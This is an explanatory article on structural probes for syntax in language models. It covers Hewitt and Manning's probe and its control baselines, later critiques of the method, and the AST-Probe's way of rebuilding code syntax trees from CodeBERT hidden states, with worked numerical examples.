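# Structural probing of code language models: does an AST probe read out the syntax tree or work it out itself?

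## What does a syntax probe measure, and why does it need a control?

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody chooses in advance. Probing is one way to find out what they represent. Researchers train a small second model, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from the vectors, and check how often it is right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes probes as among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

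A syntax probe is a probe whose target is grammatical structure. For source code, that structure is the tree that a parser builds from a program. Language models of code mostly learn without such trees, by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of text, but they might pick up the structure anyway because it helps with prediction. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion post to the 2019 paper that introduced the method, makes this case with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but the chef is the one who has no food, and a model that links "was" to "chef" will make better guesses about the next sentence. Syntax is plausibly at least as useful for predicting code, since what may legally come next depends on which brackets, loops and conditions are still open.

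### From tokens to hidden states

Take three lines of Python:

```python
for x in items:
    if x > 0:
        total += x
```

A model first splits the text into tokens, here the snippet's thirteen words, symbols and numbers. (Real vocabularies also split rarer words into pieces, and probing studies usually average the pieces' vectors to get one vector per whole token.) A lookup table then gives each token a vector, called its embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The result is the uncontextualized embedding, or layer 0. At this stage, the vectors for the three occurrences of `x` differ only because their positions differ.

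The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. If $H^0$ is the list of layer-0 vectors, each layer computes a new list from the one below it:

$$H^{\ell} = \mathrm{Transformer}_{\ell}(H^{\ell-1}), \qquad H^{\ell} = [h_0^{\ell}, \dots, h_n^{\ell}]$$

The vector $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. CodeBERT, a model trained on code and its documentation, has twelve layers, and each hidden state consists of 768 numbers.

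Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For token $i$, the layer takes dot products that measure how well its vector matches the vectors of other tokens, turns the results into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and forms a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of token $j$'s vector. The layer adds this sum to what it already had for token $i$ and processes the result further. The course slides of Wollowski (2025), in *Transformers*, show the version for models that write from left to right, where the third token's vector meets only itself and the two before it. Encoder models such as CodeBERT compare each token with those on both sides.

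After a layer or two, the `x` on the last line no longer has the same vector as the `x` on the first. Its hidden state can contain information about `total`, `+=` and perhaps the condition above. That information might amount to syntax, or it might be little more than an imprecise copy of the neighbouring tokens, a possibility Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) consider in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. A probe that receives one hidden state at a time may therefore be using information about several tokens.

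### Syntax trees of code and of English

An abstract syntax tree (AST) records how the tokens of a program group into constructs. For the snippet it looks like this, slightly simplified:

```text
for_statement
├─ for
├─ x
├─ in
├─ items
├─ :
└─ block
   └─ if_statement
      ├─ if
      ├─ comparison_operator
      │  ├─ x
      │  ├─ >
      │  └─ 0
      ├─ :
      └─ block
         └─ expression_statement
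            └─ augmented_assignment
               ├─ total
               ├─ +=
               └─ x
```

The thirteen tokens are the leaves. The other seven nodes, from `for_statement` down to `augmented_assignment`, appear nowhere in the program text. They are names of grammatical constructs, and the parser supplies them. (Tools differ in the details. The documentation of Python's *ast* module describes a tree whose node classes come straight from the language's grammar, and that tree leaves out punctuation such as the colons. The version above keeps every token, which suits probing, because every token has a hidden state.)

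The probing method came from work on English, where the usual target was a different kind of tree, the dependency tree, which links words directly to words. *Dependency Parsing*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "I prefer the morning flight through Denver". The root is "prefer", and "I" and "flight" depend on it. "The", "morning" and "Denver" depend on "flight", and "through" depends on "Denver". The tree has seven nodes, one for each word. The links may have labels such as "subject" or "object", but no node stands for a phrase. Linguists also draw phrase-structure trees, which have inner nodes for noun phrases and verb phrases, and an AST resembles those much more closely.

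This difference matters for probing because a model computes hidden states only for tokens. Every node in a dependency tree has a vector, so *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) can test whether words that are close in the tree have vectors that are close in space after a suitable linear transformation. In the Python tree, seven of the twenty nodes have no vector, so a probe has to infer from the tokens where each construct begins and ends and what its label is. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López et al., 2022) adapts the structural probe to do this.

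### What a probe is

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general definition. There is an original model $f$, already trained on some task of its own. For an input $x$ it produces a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe is a second function,

$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z},$$

which maps that representation to a guess $\hat{z}$ about some property $z$ of the input. For a syntax probe, $z$ is the tree or a set of numbers from which one can rebuild it. The simplest probes are linear: they multiply the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and perhaps add a constant. Others put one or more nonlinear layers in between and can learn a wider range of functions. That range is the probe's expressivity.

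The experimenter freezes the original model so that training changes only the probe's weights. Otherwise, training could add syntactic information to the hidden states that wasn't there before. The experimenter then fits the probe on texts with known answers and scores it on texts not used for fitting.

As Belinkov points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. We can't tell whether a score of 87.8, for example, is high without something to compare it with. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it. Even a sound positive result doesn't show whether the model uses the information in its own predictions.

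### Reading out the tree or learning to parse

When a probe rebuilds the syntax trees of unfamiliar programs well, the hidden states may already contain the tree in an accessible form, so that the probe only has to read it out. Or the states may do little more than identify the tokens, and the probe may have learned to parse by training on thousands of programs with their correct trees. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how language models reason about code, repeats this concern as a standing limitation of the method, so it is not confined to older models.

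A powerful enough probe can work out the syntax tree without the language model. Suppose we represent each token only by its position in the program and its number in the vocabulary (say, 12 for `for` and 873 for `x`), then train a very large neural network on a huge collection of programs with their trees. With enough capacity and data, the network will learn to parse Python. It will also do well on programs outside its training set, because they follow the same grammar. Testing on held-out programs can therefore detect a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to parse.

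If the same large network is then trained on the language model's hidden states, it will again score high as long as those states still identify the tokens. In the first run, the input contained no information about syntax beyond what the bare text determines, and the probe did all the parsing. In the second run, the parsing may have happened in the language model, in the probe, or partly in each, and the score would look similar in all three cases.

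Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the whole input can be recovered from a representation, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough examples. Their companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to photography. A neural network can learn to label a camera's pictures, but this doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise objects. For the same reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, treats accuracy without a baseline as uninformative.

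Real probes are much smaller than the network in this thought experiment, and their scores usually reflect a mixture of what the model represents and what the probe learns itself. The companion post gives a toy example in which a language has three word classes, Q, R and S, but the model's representation sorts words into only two groups, M and N. A probe given only the group could never separate all three classes. But real hidden states usually also contain the word's identity, so a probe can memorise during training which words belong to R and which to S. This raises its score even though the model never distinguished R from S.

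Kunz and Kuhlmann describe a continuum from vectors that contain nothing useful, so that the probe must learn the task from scratch, to vectors that encode the structure directly in human-readable form. Dense vectors from a trained network almost certainly fall in between. Whether the probe read the structure out or worked it out itself therefore probably has no clear yes-or-no answer, but one can still ask how much of the task the trained model had already done.

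Keeping the probe simple helps, because a small probe can do less by itself. Hewitt and Manning chose a simple probe on purpose and conceded that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their method. But Kunz and Kuhlmann object that no theory shows that a given classifier, with a given amount of training data, is too weak to learn the task. So experimenters have to measure what the probe can do without the model's help.

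### Changing the representation or changing the labels

One family of controls keeps the task and changes the representation. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe afresh, on the same programs and the same trees, but takes the vectors from a source that should not contain the tree. Hewitt and Manning's rule is that such a source should offer features useful for training a parser without being able to parse. Uncontextualized embeddings are the plainest choice, since they identify the tokens and no layer has yet combined them. A randomly initialised model goes a step further. It has the architecture of the trained model, and often its trained embedding layer too, but the weights in the other layers are random. Its hidden states therefore do mix information from different tokens, only without anything that training taught the model about which mixtures are useful. The gap is then

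$$\text{gap} = \text{score on the trained model} - \text{score on the control}.$$

The other family keeps the representation and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign each distinct word a random output and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. In the Python snippet, every `x` might get label 17 and every `+=` label 4. No language model can have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

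The two families measure different things. A random-label task directly tests how much a probe can memorise. A comparison with random or uncontextualized vectors shows how well the same probe does without the model's training. The companion post notes that this comparison does not directly measure the probe's capacity to make decisions on its own.

Research on the syntax of code has nevertheless relied mainly on the first family. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado, following Hewitt and Manning, ask whether their probe can learn to parse from any informative representation of code. The argument is that plain embeddings and random hidden states identify the tokens, so a probe that could parse for itself should do well on them. If it does poorly on them and well on the trained model, it cannot be doing all the parsing, and the difference must come from something that training put into the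 hidden states. The argument's conclusion is that this something is the syntax tree.

Much of this is reasonable, but it relies on two assumptions that the gap does not test. The first is that the control vectors give the probe the same raw material as the trained ones, in a form about as easy to use. The second is that training added the tree itself rather than a simpler cue that helps the probe guess the tree. The rest of the discussion examines both assumptions, starting with the English experiment that the argument came from.

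## How did Hewitt and Manning check that their probe had not learned to parse?

In the sentence that begins "The chef who went to the store was", the words "store" and "was" are next to each other but four links apart in the dependency tree. "Chef" and "was" are six places apart in the sentence but directly linked in the tree. Hewitt and Manning wanted to know whether a language model's vectors reflect closeness in the tree as well as closeness in the sentence. They studied ELMo and BERT, two English models that were new at the time and are small by today's standards. Their study is relevant here because researchers later applied its method, including the controls, to code.

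### From a tree to distances and back

The tree distance $d_T(w_i, w_j)$ is the number of links on the path between two words. A full list of these distances determines the tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are exactly the linked pairs. So a probe can output one number for each pair of words instead of a tree.

The structural probe computes that number with a single matrix $B$. It takes the hidden states of two words, each a list of $m$ numbers, multiplies their difference by $B$, which has $k$ rows and $m$ columns, and squares the length of the result:

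$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The probe consists only of the matrix $B$, which is the same for every sentence. A hidden state represents much besides syntax, so $B$ is meant to pick out the part of the space that encodes the tree, and it can shrink or discard the other directions.

Training adjusts $B$ so that the predicted numbers approach the true distances:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} L_s, \qquad L_s = \frac{1}{n_s^2} \sum_{i,j} \bigl|\, d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 - d_T(w_i, w_j) \,\bigr|$$

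Here $L_s$ is the loss for sentence $s$, and $n_s$ is the number of words in it. Dividing by $n_s^2$ compensates for long sentences having far more word pairs than short ones. The sentences and their trees come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text.

For a new sentence, the probe predicts the distance between every pair of words. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The main score, the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of true links that appear in this tree, ignoring punctuation and link direction. Hewitt and Manning also report how well the predicted distances rank all word pairs, including those with no direct link.

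Distances don't determine which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning train a separate depth probe with its own matrix $B$. The squared length $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$ of a word's transformed vector should equal the word's depth, which is its number of links from the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

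### A four-word example

Take "She often reads novels". The root is "reads", and the other three words depend on it. Suppose a toy model gives each word a hidden state of four numbers:

| Word | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 0, 5) |
| often | (0, 1, 0, −2) |
| reads | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| novels | (0, 0, 1, 4) |

The fourth number represents something unrelated to syntax, and it spoils the raw distances. The squared distance from "She" to "reads" is 1 + 4 = 5, but from "She" to "novels" it is only 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so a minimum spanning tree on the raw vectors attaches "She" to "novels". Now let $B$ delete the fourth number:

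$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Reads" is at the origin, and each of the other words is one unit away along its own axis. The squared distance is 1 between "reads" and each other word, and 2 between any two of the other words, which exactly matches the distances in the tree.

Plain distances could not match the tree distances in "She often reads novels". "She", "often" and "novels" are each 1 away from "reads" and 2 away from each other, so "reads" would have to be the midpoint between "She" and "often" and also between "She" and "novels". But then "often" and "novels" would land on the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2. Hewitt and Manning had found by trial that squared distances worked better, but they left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered one in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). If every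 link in a tree is a unit step in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between the ends of a path of $m$ links is $m$. Any tree with $n$ words fits into $n-1$ dimensions this way. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a model could get close to this arrangement by placing each word a unit step in a random direction from the word it depends on.

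Real predictions are noisier. In BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link ran from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, where the exact arrangement would give 1 throughout. Say a trained probe returns these numbers for the example:

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| She – often | 2 | 1.6 |
| She – reads | 1 | 1.3 |
| She – novels | 2 | 2.4 |
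| often – reads | 1 | 0.9 |
| often – novels | 2 | 1.8 |
| reads – novels | 1 | 1.1 |

The errors add up to 1.5. The double sum in the formula counts each pair twice, so this sentence contributes 3/16, or about 0.19, to the loss. The spanning tree contains the three true links, at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so UUAS is 100 despite the errors. If the prediction for "She – often" dropped to 1.2, that link would replace "She – reads" and UUAS would fall to 67.

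But linking each word to the next, ignoring syntax, also scores 67, since "often – reads" and "reads – novels" happen to be true links. English trees contain many links between neighbours, so a middling score may mean very little.

### The four baselines

Hewitt and Manning chose four baselines to fit their rule of useful features without the ability to parse.

LINEAR is the chain just described, which links each word to the next and uses no vectors. Any model that encodes word positions should be able to match it, so a score has to exceed LINEAR's to count as evidence of syntax.

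ELMo0 is ELMo's bottom layer, which computes a vector for each word from its spelling and nothing else. It tests whether the probe can build trees out of fixed affinities between words, such as "the" tending to go with nouns. The probe can't get far on these vectors, because a word has the same one in every sentence. The distance between "store" and "was" should be 1 in "The store was out of food" and 4 in the sentence about the chef, but the probe must return the same number for both. Worse, two occurrences of "the" in one sentence have identical vectors, so their predicted distance is zero whatever $B$ is. (Layer 0 of CodeBERT is a more generous control, because it includes a vector for each token's position.)

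Decay0 adds context by replacing each word's vector with a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence. The weights halve with every step of distance. For "reads" in the example, the relative weights are 1 for "reads" itself, ½ each for "often" and "novels", and ¼ for "She". Neighbouring words get similar averages, which gives the probe a rough indication of which words are close together. If the probe did as well on Decay0 as on ELMo's upper layers, this kind of averaging could explain its success on those layers.

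Proj0 passes the trained ELMo0 vectors through a BiLSTM with random weights. A BiLSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, carrying information along from word to word. ELMo's upper layers are also BiLSTMs, and Proj0 has the same number of dimensions, 1,024. It therefore has the same representational capacity as ELMo1, the first of those layers, but its BiLSTM weights are untrained. Proj0 tests whether mixing information between words in this way is enough for the probe to recover syntax trees.

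| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

From these results, Hewitt and Manning conclude that their probe can't simply "learn to parse" on top of any informative representation. The trained models do beat every baseline on every measure. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which baseline one subtracts. ELMo1 leads ELMo0 by 50.2 points and Proj0 by only 17.2. The random network covers more than a third of the distance from the chain to ELMo1, although Hewitt and Manning looked at its trees and found mostly simple departures from a chain. (Why random networks score this well is a subject for later.)

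With ELMo0 vectors, which contain no context, the depth probe still finds the root of more than half the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and verbs can be identified from the vectors. The same vectors are nearly useless for predicting links, so a baseline that fails at one part of a tree may do well at another.

The comparison with Proj0 is cleanest for ELMo1, which differs from it mainly in training. BERT also differs in architecture, as a transformer with 12 or 24 layers. The experiment did not include a BERT with random weights, so BERT's lead of 20.0 or 22.7 points over Proj0 could come partly from its architecture. Hernández López and colleagues control for this in code models by using a randomly initialised copy of CodeBERT.

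### The argument from the gap

Hewitt and Manning don't number their steps, but the reasoning from the table to the conclusion comes to something like this:

1. If the probe could parse by itself, it would score high on any vectors that contain the raw material for parsing, that is, which words occur and in what order.
2. The control vectors contain this raw material, in a form about as easy for the probe to use as in the trained model's hidden states.
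3. The probe scores much lower on the control vectors than on the trained model's hidden states.
4. So the probe is not doing all the parsing by itself, and training has put something into the hidden states that raises the score. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Nothing simpler than the syntax tree would raise the score by that much.
6. So the hidden states contain the tree, and the probe reads it out. (From 4 and 5.)

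Only premise 3 is a measurement. Premise 2 is plainly false of ELMo0, which has no information about word order, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge. The argument therefore depends mostly on Proj0. Proj0 does receive both the words and their order, but its random network may scramble them so that a linear probe can't easily recover them. A low score would then reflect the scrambling as much as the probe's inability to parse. The only experimental support for premise 5 here is that the baselines exclude a few specific cues, such as adjacency.

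The version for code also has a small logical gap. Hernández López and colleagues reason that if their probe is valid, the trained models should outscore the baselines. They find that the trained models do, and conclude that the probe is valid. Strictly, this conclusion also requires that the trained models would not outscore the baselines if the probe were invalid, which holds only if something like premises 2 and 5 is true.

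The probe's form offers some independent support for step 4. It looks at two hidden states at a time and never consults a third word. Whether "store" belongs with "was" depends on what came before them, so if the probe reliably gets such cases right, information about the rest of the sentence must already be in the two vectors. Some network has combined the words, and it wasn't the probe. (It could in principle have been a random network, which is why the experiment needs Proj0.)

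Hewitt and Manning also varied the size of the probe. In the main experiment, $B$ is square, which for 1,024-dimensional vectors means about a million weights. They then limited the number of rows $k$, which caps the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions it can keep. UUAS stopped rising at a rank of 64 or 128 in all three models they tried, which they took as a sign that the models encode syntax compactly. The result is also mildly reassuring about the probe. A matrix with 64 rows has only about 65,000 weights, and if the probe were learning a lot of grammar by itself, one might expect more weights to help. But this evidence is weak, because extra rows let a linear probe keep more directions without letting it do a different kind of computation. Also, by the Pythagorean construction, 64 dimensions are enough to represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly, and almost every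 sentence in the test data is shorter than that.

### Changing the training objective

Reviewers of the 2019 paper pointed out that, to get a tree, one could simply train a probe to predict which word each word depends on, as many parsers do. Hewitt and Manning replied that they were testing the stricter claim that every pair of words, not just each linked pair, has the right distance.

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, doubted that this called for a special design. They kept the matrix $B$ and the distance it defines, and changed only the quantity that training minimises. Their version uses the loss of an older parsing method, the structured perceptron:

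$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{true tree}} d_B(i,j) \;-\; \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{predicted tree}} d_B(i,j)$$

The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, so its total can't exceed the true tree's, and the loss is zero when the two trees match. In the noisy table for "She often reads novels", the predicted tree is right, so the perceptron's loss is zero, whereas the structural probe would still be trained to correct all six distances. If "She – often" dropped to 1.2, the true tree would total 3.3 and the predicted tree 3.2 (taking the table's numbers as the distances), giving a loss of 0.1. The perceptron can succeed by sorting pairs into "near" and "far" and letting the spanning-tree algorithm build the tree.

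On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, the perceptron beat the structural probe on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher correlation of distances in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the difference in correlation shrank to an average of 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS because it is familiar and they see no prior reason to prefer the correlation.

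One of their reviewers objected that if the loss refers to whole trees, one can no longer tell whether the probe discovered trees organically. They answered that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted to pairwise distances. Their answer is hard to dispute, because both probes learn from correct parses and neither discovers trees without supervision.

So UUAS does not directly measure how much syntax a model has, because it can rise by eleven points with the same model and the same number of weights in the probe. The effect on the gap between a trained model and a random network is less clear, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues probed only the trained model. The perceptron might have raised a random network's score just as much, or more.

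White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned a different choice, the restriction to linear transformations. They replaced the squared distance with

$$2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which needs no additional learned weights. This quantity grows with the linear distance but levels off at 2, so all the distant pairs look about equally far apart. UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. They infer that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly, and they point out that the formula resembles the one BERT uses to compute attention weights. Two other non-linear formulas brought no consistent gain.

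The gain has a simpler explanation. The new quantity always rises when the old one rises, so for any given $B$ the two rank the word pairs identically. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that ranking. The linear probe could therefore have produced every tree that the non-linear probe did, using the same matrix, so the gain must come from training finding a better matrix. White and colleagues note that because the new quantity levels off, training concentrates on nearby pairs, which are the ones that matter for UUAS. Their result is therefore close to Hall Maudslay's. It is good evidence that the objective matters, but much weaker evidence of a non-linear code for syntax. They didn't run random vectors through the new probe either, and they decided against control tasks because those label single words, while a tree belongs to a whole sentence.

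### The probe on newer models

Researchers still use the 2019 protocol and have learned more about its weaknesses. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied it to Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probe favoured words that stand close together. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tends to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Adding a few adverbs between subject and verb cut its accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points, and for words ten levels deep in a tree it did no better than the raw hidden states. Overall, it still far outscored both the raw states and a baseline that uses only the distance between words. This matters for premise 5, since some of what looks like syntax may be proximity, but proximity can't fully explain the 2019 results, because LINEAR, Decay0 and Proj0 also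 provide it.

A high UUAS is also a poor guide to a model's behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Manning co-wrote, compared the UUAS of 32 models with their performance on a grammar test, where a model should give the acceptable sentence of a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. It found no significant relationship across the whole test. Even when the probe recovered the link that a test item depended on, the model got the item right only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. The hidden states may contain a link that the model doesn't use, or the model may use it in a form that the probe can't read.

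Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, partly addressed the worry that a probe might parse for itself. They trained rank-64 probes on ordinary dependency distances in 13 current models, then compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". The embedded subject and verb are one link apart in all three, so a probe that had only learned the training target should predict the same distance for each. Relative to the first type, the predicted distance grew in the second and shrank in the third, in every model and at a majority of layers. Chen and Chin attribute the pattern to finer clause structure that the training trees leave out. The shifts are modest, roughly 5 to 20 per cent of the distance, and concern one construction, so they are evidence that the hidden states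 contain some structure beyond the probe's training labels, but not that they contain whole trees.

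## How does the AST-Probe rebuild a syntax tree from hidden states?

The 2019 structural probe needs a vector for every node of the tree, but the inner nodes of an AST have none. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado solve this by assigning the inner nodes to the gaps between tokens. A binary tree with $n$ leaves, in which every inner node has exactly two children, has $n-1$ inner nodes, and a row of $n$ tokens has $n-1$ gaps. So if the AST is binary, each inner node can have its own gap, and a probe can predict what belongs there from the hidden states on either side.

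ASTs aren't binary, so the method first converts each one to a binary tree. It then writes that tree as three lists, $d$, $c$ and $u$, which the probe learns to predict. Both conversions are reversible, so the method can turn the predicted lists back into a complete AST with labels.

### Making the tree binary

The paper's own example has two lines of Python:

```python
selected = element
break
```

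They form a block with this AST:

```text
block
├─ expression_statement
│  └─ assignment
│     ├─ selected
│     ├─ =
│     └─ element
└─ break_statement
   └─ break
```

The conversion rules come from Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Straight to the Tree*, who designed them for parsing English and Chinese. When a construct has another construct as its only child, the two merge. Here `expression_statement` and `assignment` become one node with a double label. When a construct has more than two children, the first stays where it is and the others move under a new node with the empty label ∅. (Any split would do, and Shen and colleagues simply chose the leftmost.) When a construct contains a single token and nothing else, its node disappears and the token takes over the label, as `break` does with `break_statement`. The result is

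```text
block
├─ expression_statement-assignment
│  ├─ selected
│  └─ ∅
│     ├─ =
│     └─ element
└─ break   [label: break_statement]
```

with four leaves and three inner nodes. To get the AST back, one deletes each ∅ node and gives its children to its parent, separates the merged labels, and puts `break_statement` back above `break`.

### Three lists for one tree

For any two neighbouring tokens, the lowest common ancestor is the lowest node that has both of them beneath it. In a binary tree, each inner node is the lowest common ancestor of exactly one neighbouring pair, which is how it gets its gap. The list $d$ records the height of that node, counted in steps down to the deepest leaf below it, and $c$ records its label:

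| Gap | $d$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| `selected` – `=` | 2 | expression_statement-assignment |
| `=` – `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element` – `break` | 3 | block |

The third list, $u$, contains an entry for each token, which is the label the token took over or ∅ if it took over none. In the example, $u$ is (∅, ∅, ∅, break_statement).

The numbers in $d$ are called syntactic distances, but they aren't the tree distances of the 2019 probe, which count the links between two words. In the original AST, `selected` and `=` are two links apart, and so are `=` and `element`. Their syntactic distances are 2 and 1. Only the order of the numbers matters. If $\tilde d_i$ is the true height for gap $i$, then any list $d$ is valid as long as

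$$\operatorname{sign}(d_i - d_j) = \operatorname{sign}(\tilde d_i - \tilde d_j)$$

for every pair of gaps. The list (5, 0.2, 90) describes the example just as well as (2, 1, 3).

The three-line loop from the start of the discussion, with `for x in items` on its first line, has thirteen tokens and therefore twelve gaps. Under the same rules its list is

$$d = (10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1).$$

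The numbers fall from left to right, except for a rise just after `0`, where the comparison `x > 0` ends. They fall partly because the leftmost split separates a construct's children one at a time, so later splits are deeper in the tree, and partly because blocks come at the end of the loops and conditions they belong to.

*CoHalLo* (2025), a method for locating hallucinations in generated code, reuses the binary trees, the three lists and the projection, but describes $d$ as the path length from the root to the common ancestor. The example's list would then be (1, 2, 0). This works equally well if the reconstruction splits at the smallest number first instead of the largest.

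### Rebuilding the tree

With heights in $d$, the largest number marks the root, because the root is the highest node. The algorithm splits the tokens there and repeats the procedure on each part. For the example it runs as follows:

1. The tokens are `selected = element break`, with distances (2, 1, 3). The largest is 3, so the first split falls between `element` and `break`. The new node gets that gap's label, `block`.
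2. The right-hand part is the single token `break`. It becomes a leaf, and $u$ supplies its label, `break_statement`.
3. The left-hand part is `selected = element`, with distances (2, 1). The larger is 2, so the split falls after `selected`, and the node gets the label `expression_statement-assignment`.
4. What remains is `= element`, with the single distance 1. The split produces a node labelled ∅ with two leaves.

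Undoing the conversion then gives the original AST.

Suppose the probe had returned (1, 2, 3), with the first two numbers in the wrong order. The first split would be the same, but the second would fall between `=` and `element`. Each label is attached to a gap between tokens, so ∅ would now cover `selected = element`, and the assignment label would cover only `selected =`. Removing the ∅ node would then make `element` a direct child of the block. This one ranking error would put two constructs over the wrong tokens even though every label was correct.

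Because the splitting procedure scores the gaps between tokens, it avoids a bias towards certain trees that could inflate the score. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) describe this bias, and scoring gaps as a way to avoid it, in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*. The parser they examined uses a similar algorithm but scores words instead. It can produce only 13 of the 14 binary trees for a five-word sentence, and a shrinking fraction for longer ones. It also favours trees that branch to the right, as English trees tend to.

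Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, gave random scores to an algorithm that splits a sentence at the gap with the largest score. Its agreement with the correct trees was nearly the same on English and on English with the word order reversed (F1 of 18.30 and 18.27 out of 100). Trees that always branch to the right scored 35.82 and 10.40. So splitting at the largest score does not by itself favor left or right branching. If the AST-Probe's trees lean to the right, the lean comes from the predicted distances.

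### From hidden states to distances and labels

To predict the three lists, the probe first discards most of each hidden state. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado assume that syntax occupies a low-dimensional part of the hidden-state space, the syntactic subspace $S$. Every hidden state is then the sum of two parts,

$$h_i = P_S(h_i) + P_{S^\perp}(h_i),$$

where the first lies inside the subspace and the second is perpendicular to it. The probe keeps only the first part. A matrix $B$ with $m_2$ rows and $m_1$ columns does the projecting, so that $Bh_i$ is a list of $m_2$ coordinates within the subspace. In the main experiments $m_1$ is 768, the length of a hidden state, and $m_2$ is 128.

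The rows of $B$ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. $B$ is therefore a projection that keeps some directions and drops the rest, without stretching or shrinking the ones it keeps.

The predicted distance for the gap between tokens $i-1$ and $i$ is the squared distance between their projected vectors:

$$\hat d_i = \lVert Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i \rVert^2.$$

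For the labels, the probe learns one vector of 128 numbers for each label that can occur in $c$, a set called $C$, and another for each label that can occur in $u$, a set called $U$. It takes the dot product of the difference between the two projected vectors with every vector in $C$, and the label with the highest result wins:

$$\hat c_i = \arg\max_{v \in C}\; (Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i) \cdot v.$$

Labels for single tokens work in the same way, with $Bh_i$ in place of the difference and $U$ in place of $C$.

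Earlier work on multilingual BERT gives some reason to expect that the difference between two vectors can reveal the label of a construct. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), difference vectors between words linked by a grammatical dependency, projected with a structural probe, formed clusters that largely matched relations such as subject and object, even across languages. The AST-Probe instead uses the difference between adjacent tokens, such as `element` and `break`, which may not depend on each other, and the label it must predict may belong to a construct that extends far beyond both.

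### What training rewards

The loss has four parts:

$$L = L_d + L_c + L_u + \lambda\,\lVert BB^{T} - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first compares the predicted distances of every two gaps in a program:

$$L_d = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \operatorname{sign}(\tilde d_i - \tilde d_j)(\hat d_i - \hat d_j)\bigr).$$

A pair of gaps adds nothing to the loss once its distances are in the right order and at least 1 apart. If the probe predicts (2.6, 1.9, 4.0) for the example, the first two distances are in the right order but only 0.7 apart, so they add 0.3, and the other two pairs add nothing. With (1.9, 2.6, 4.0), the first pair is in the wrong order and adds 1.7. Shen and colleagues introduced this loss because fitting exact heights would penalize predictions that already give the right tree. When they trained their English parser on squared errors instead, its F1 fell from 91.8 to 90.1.

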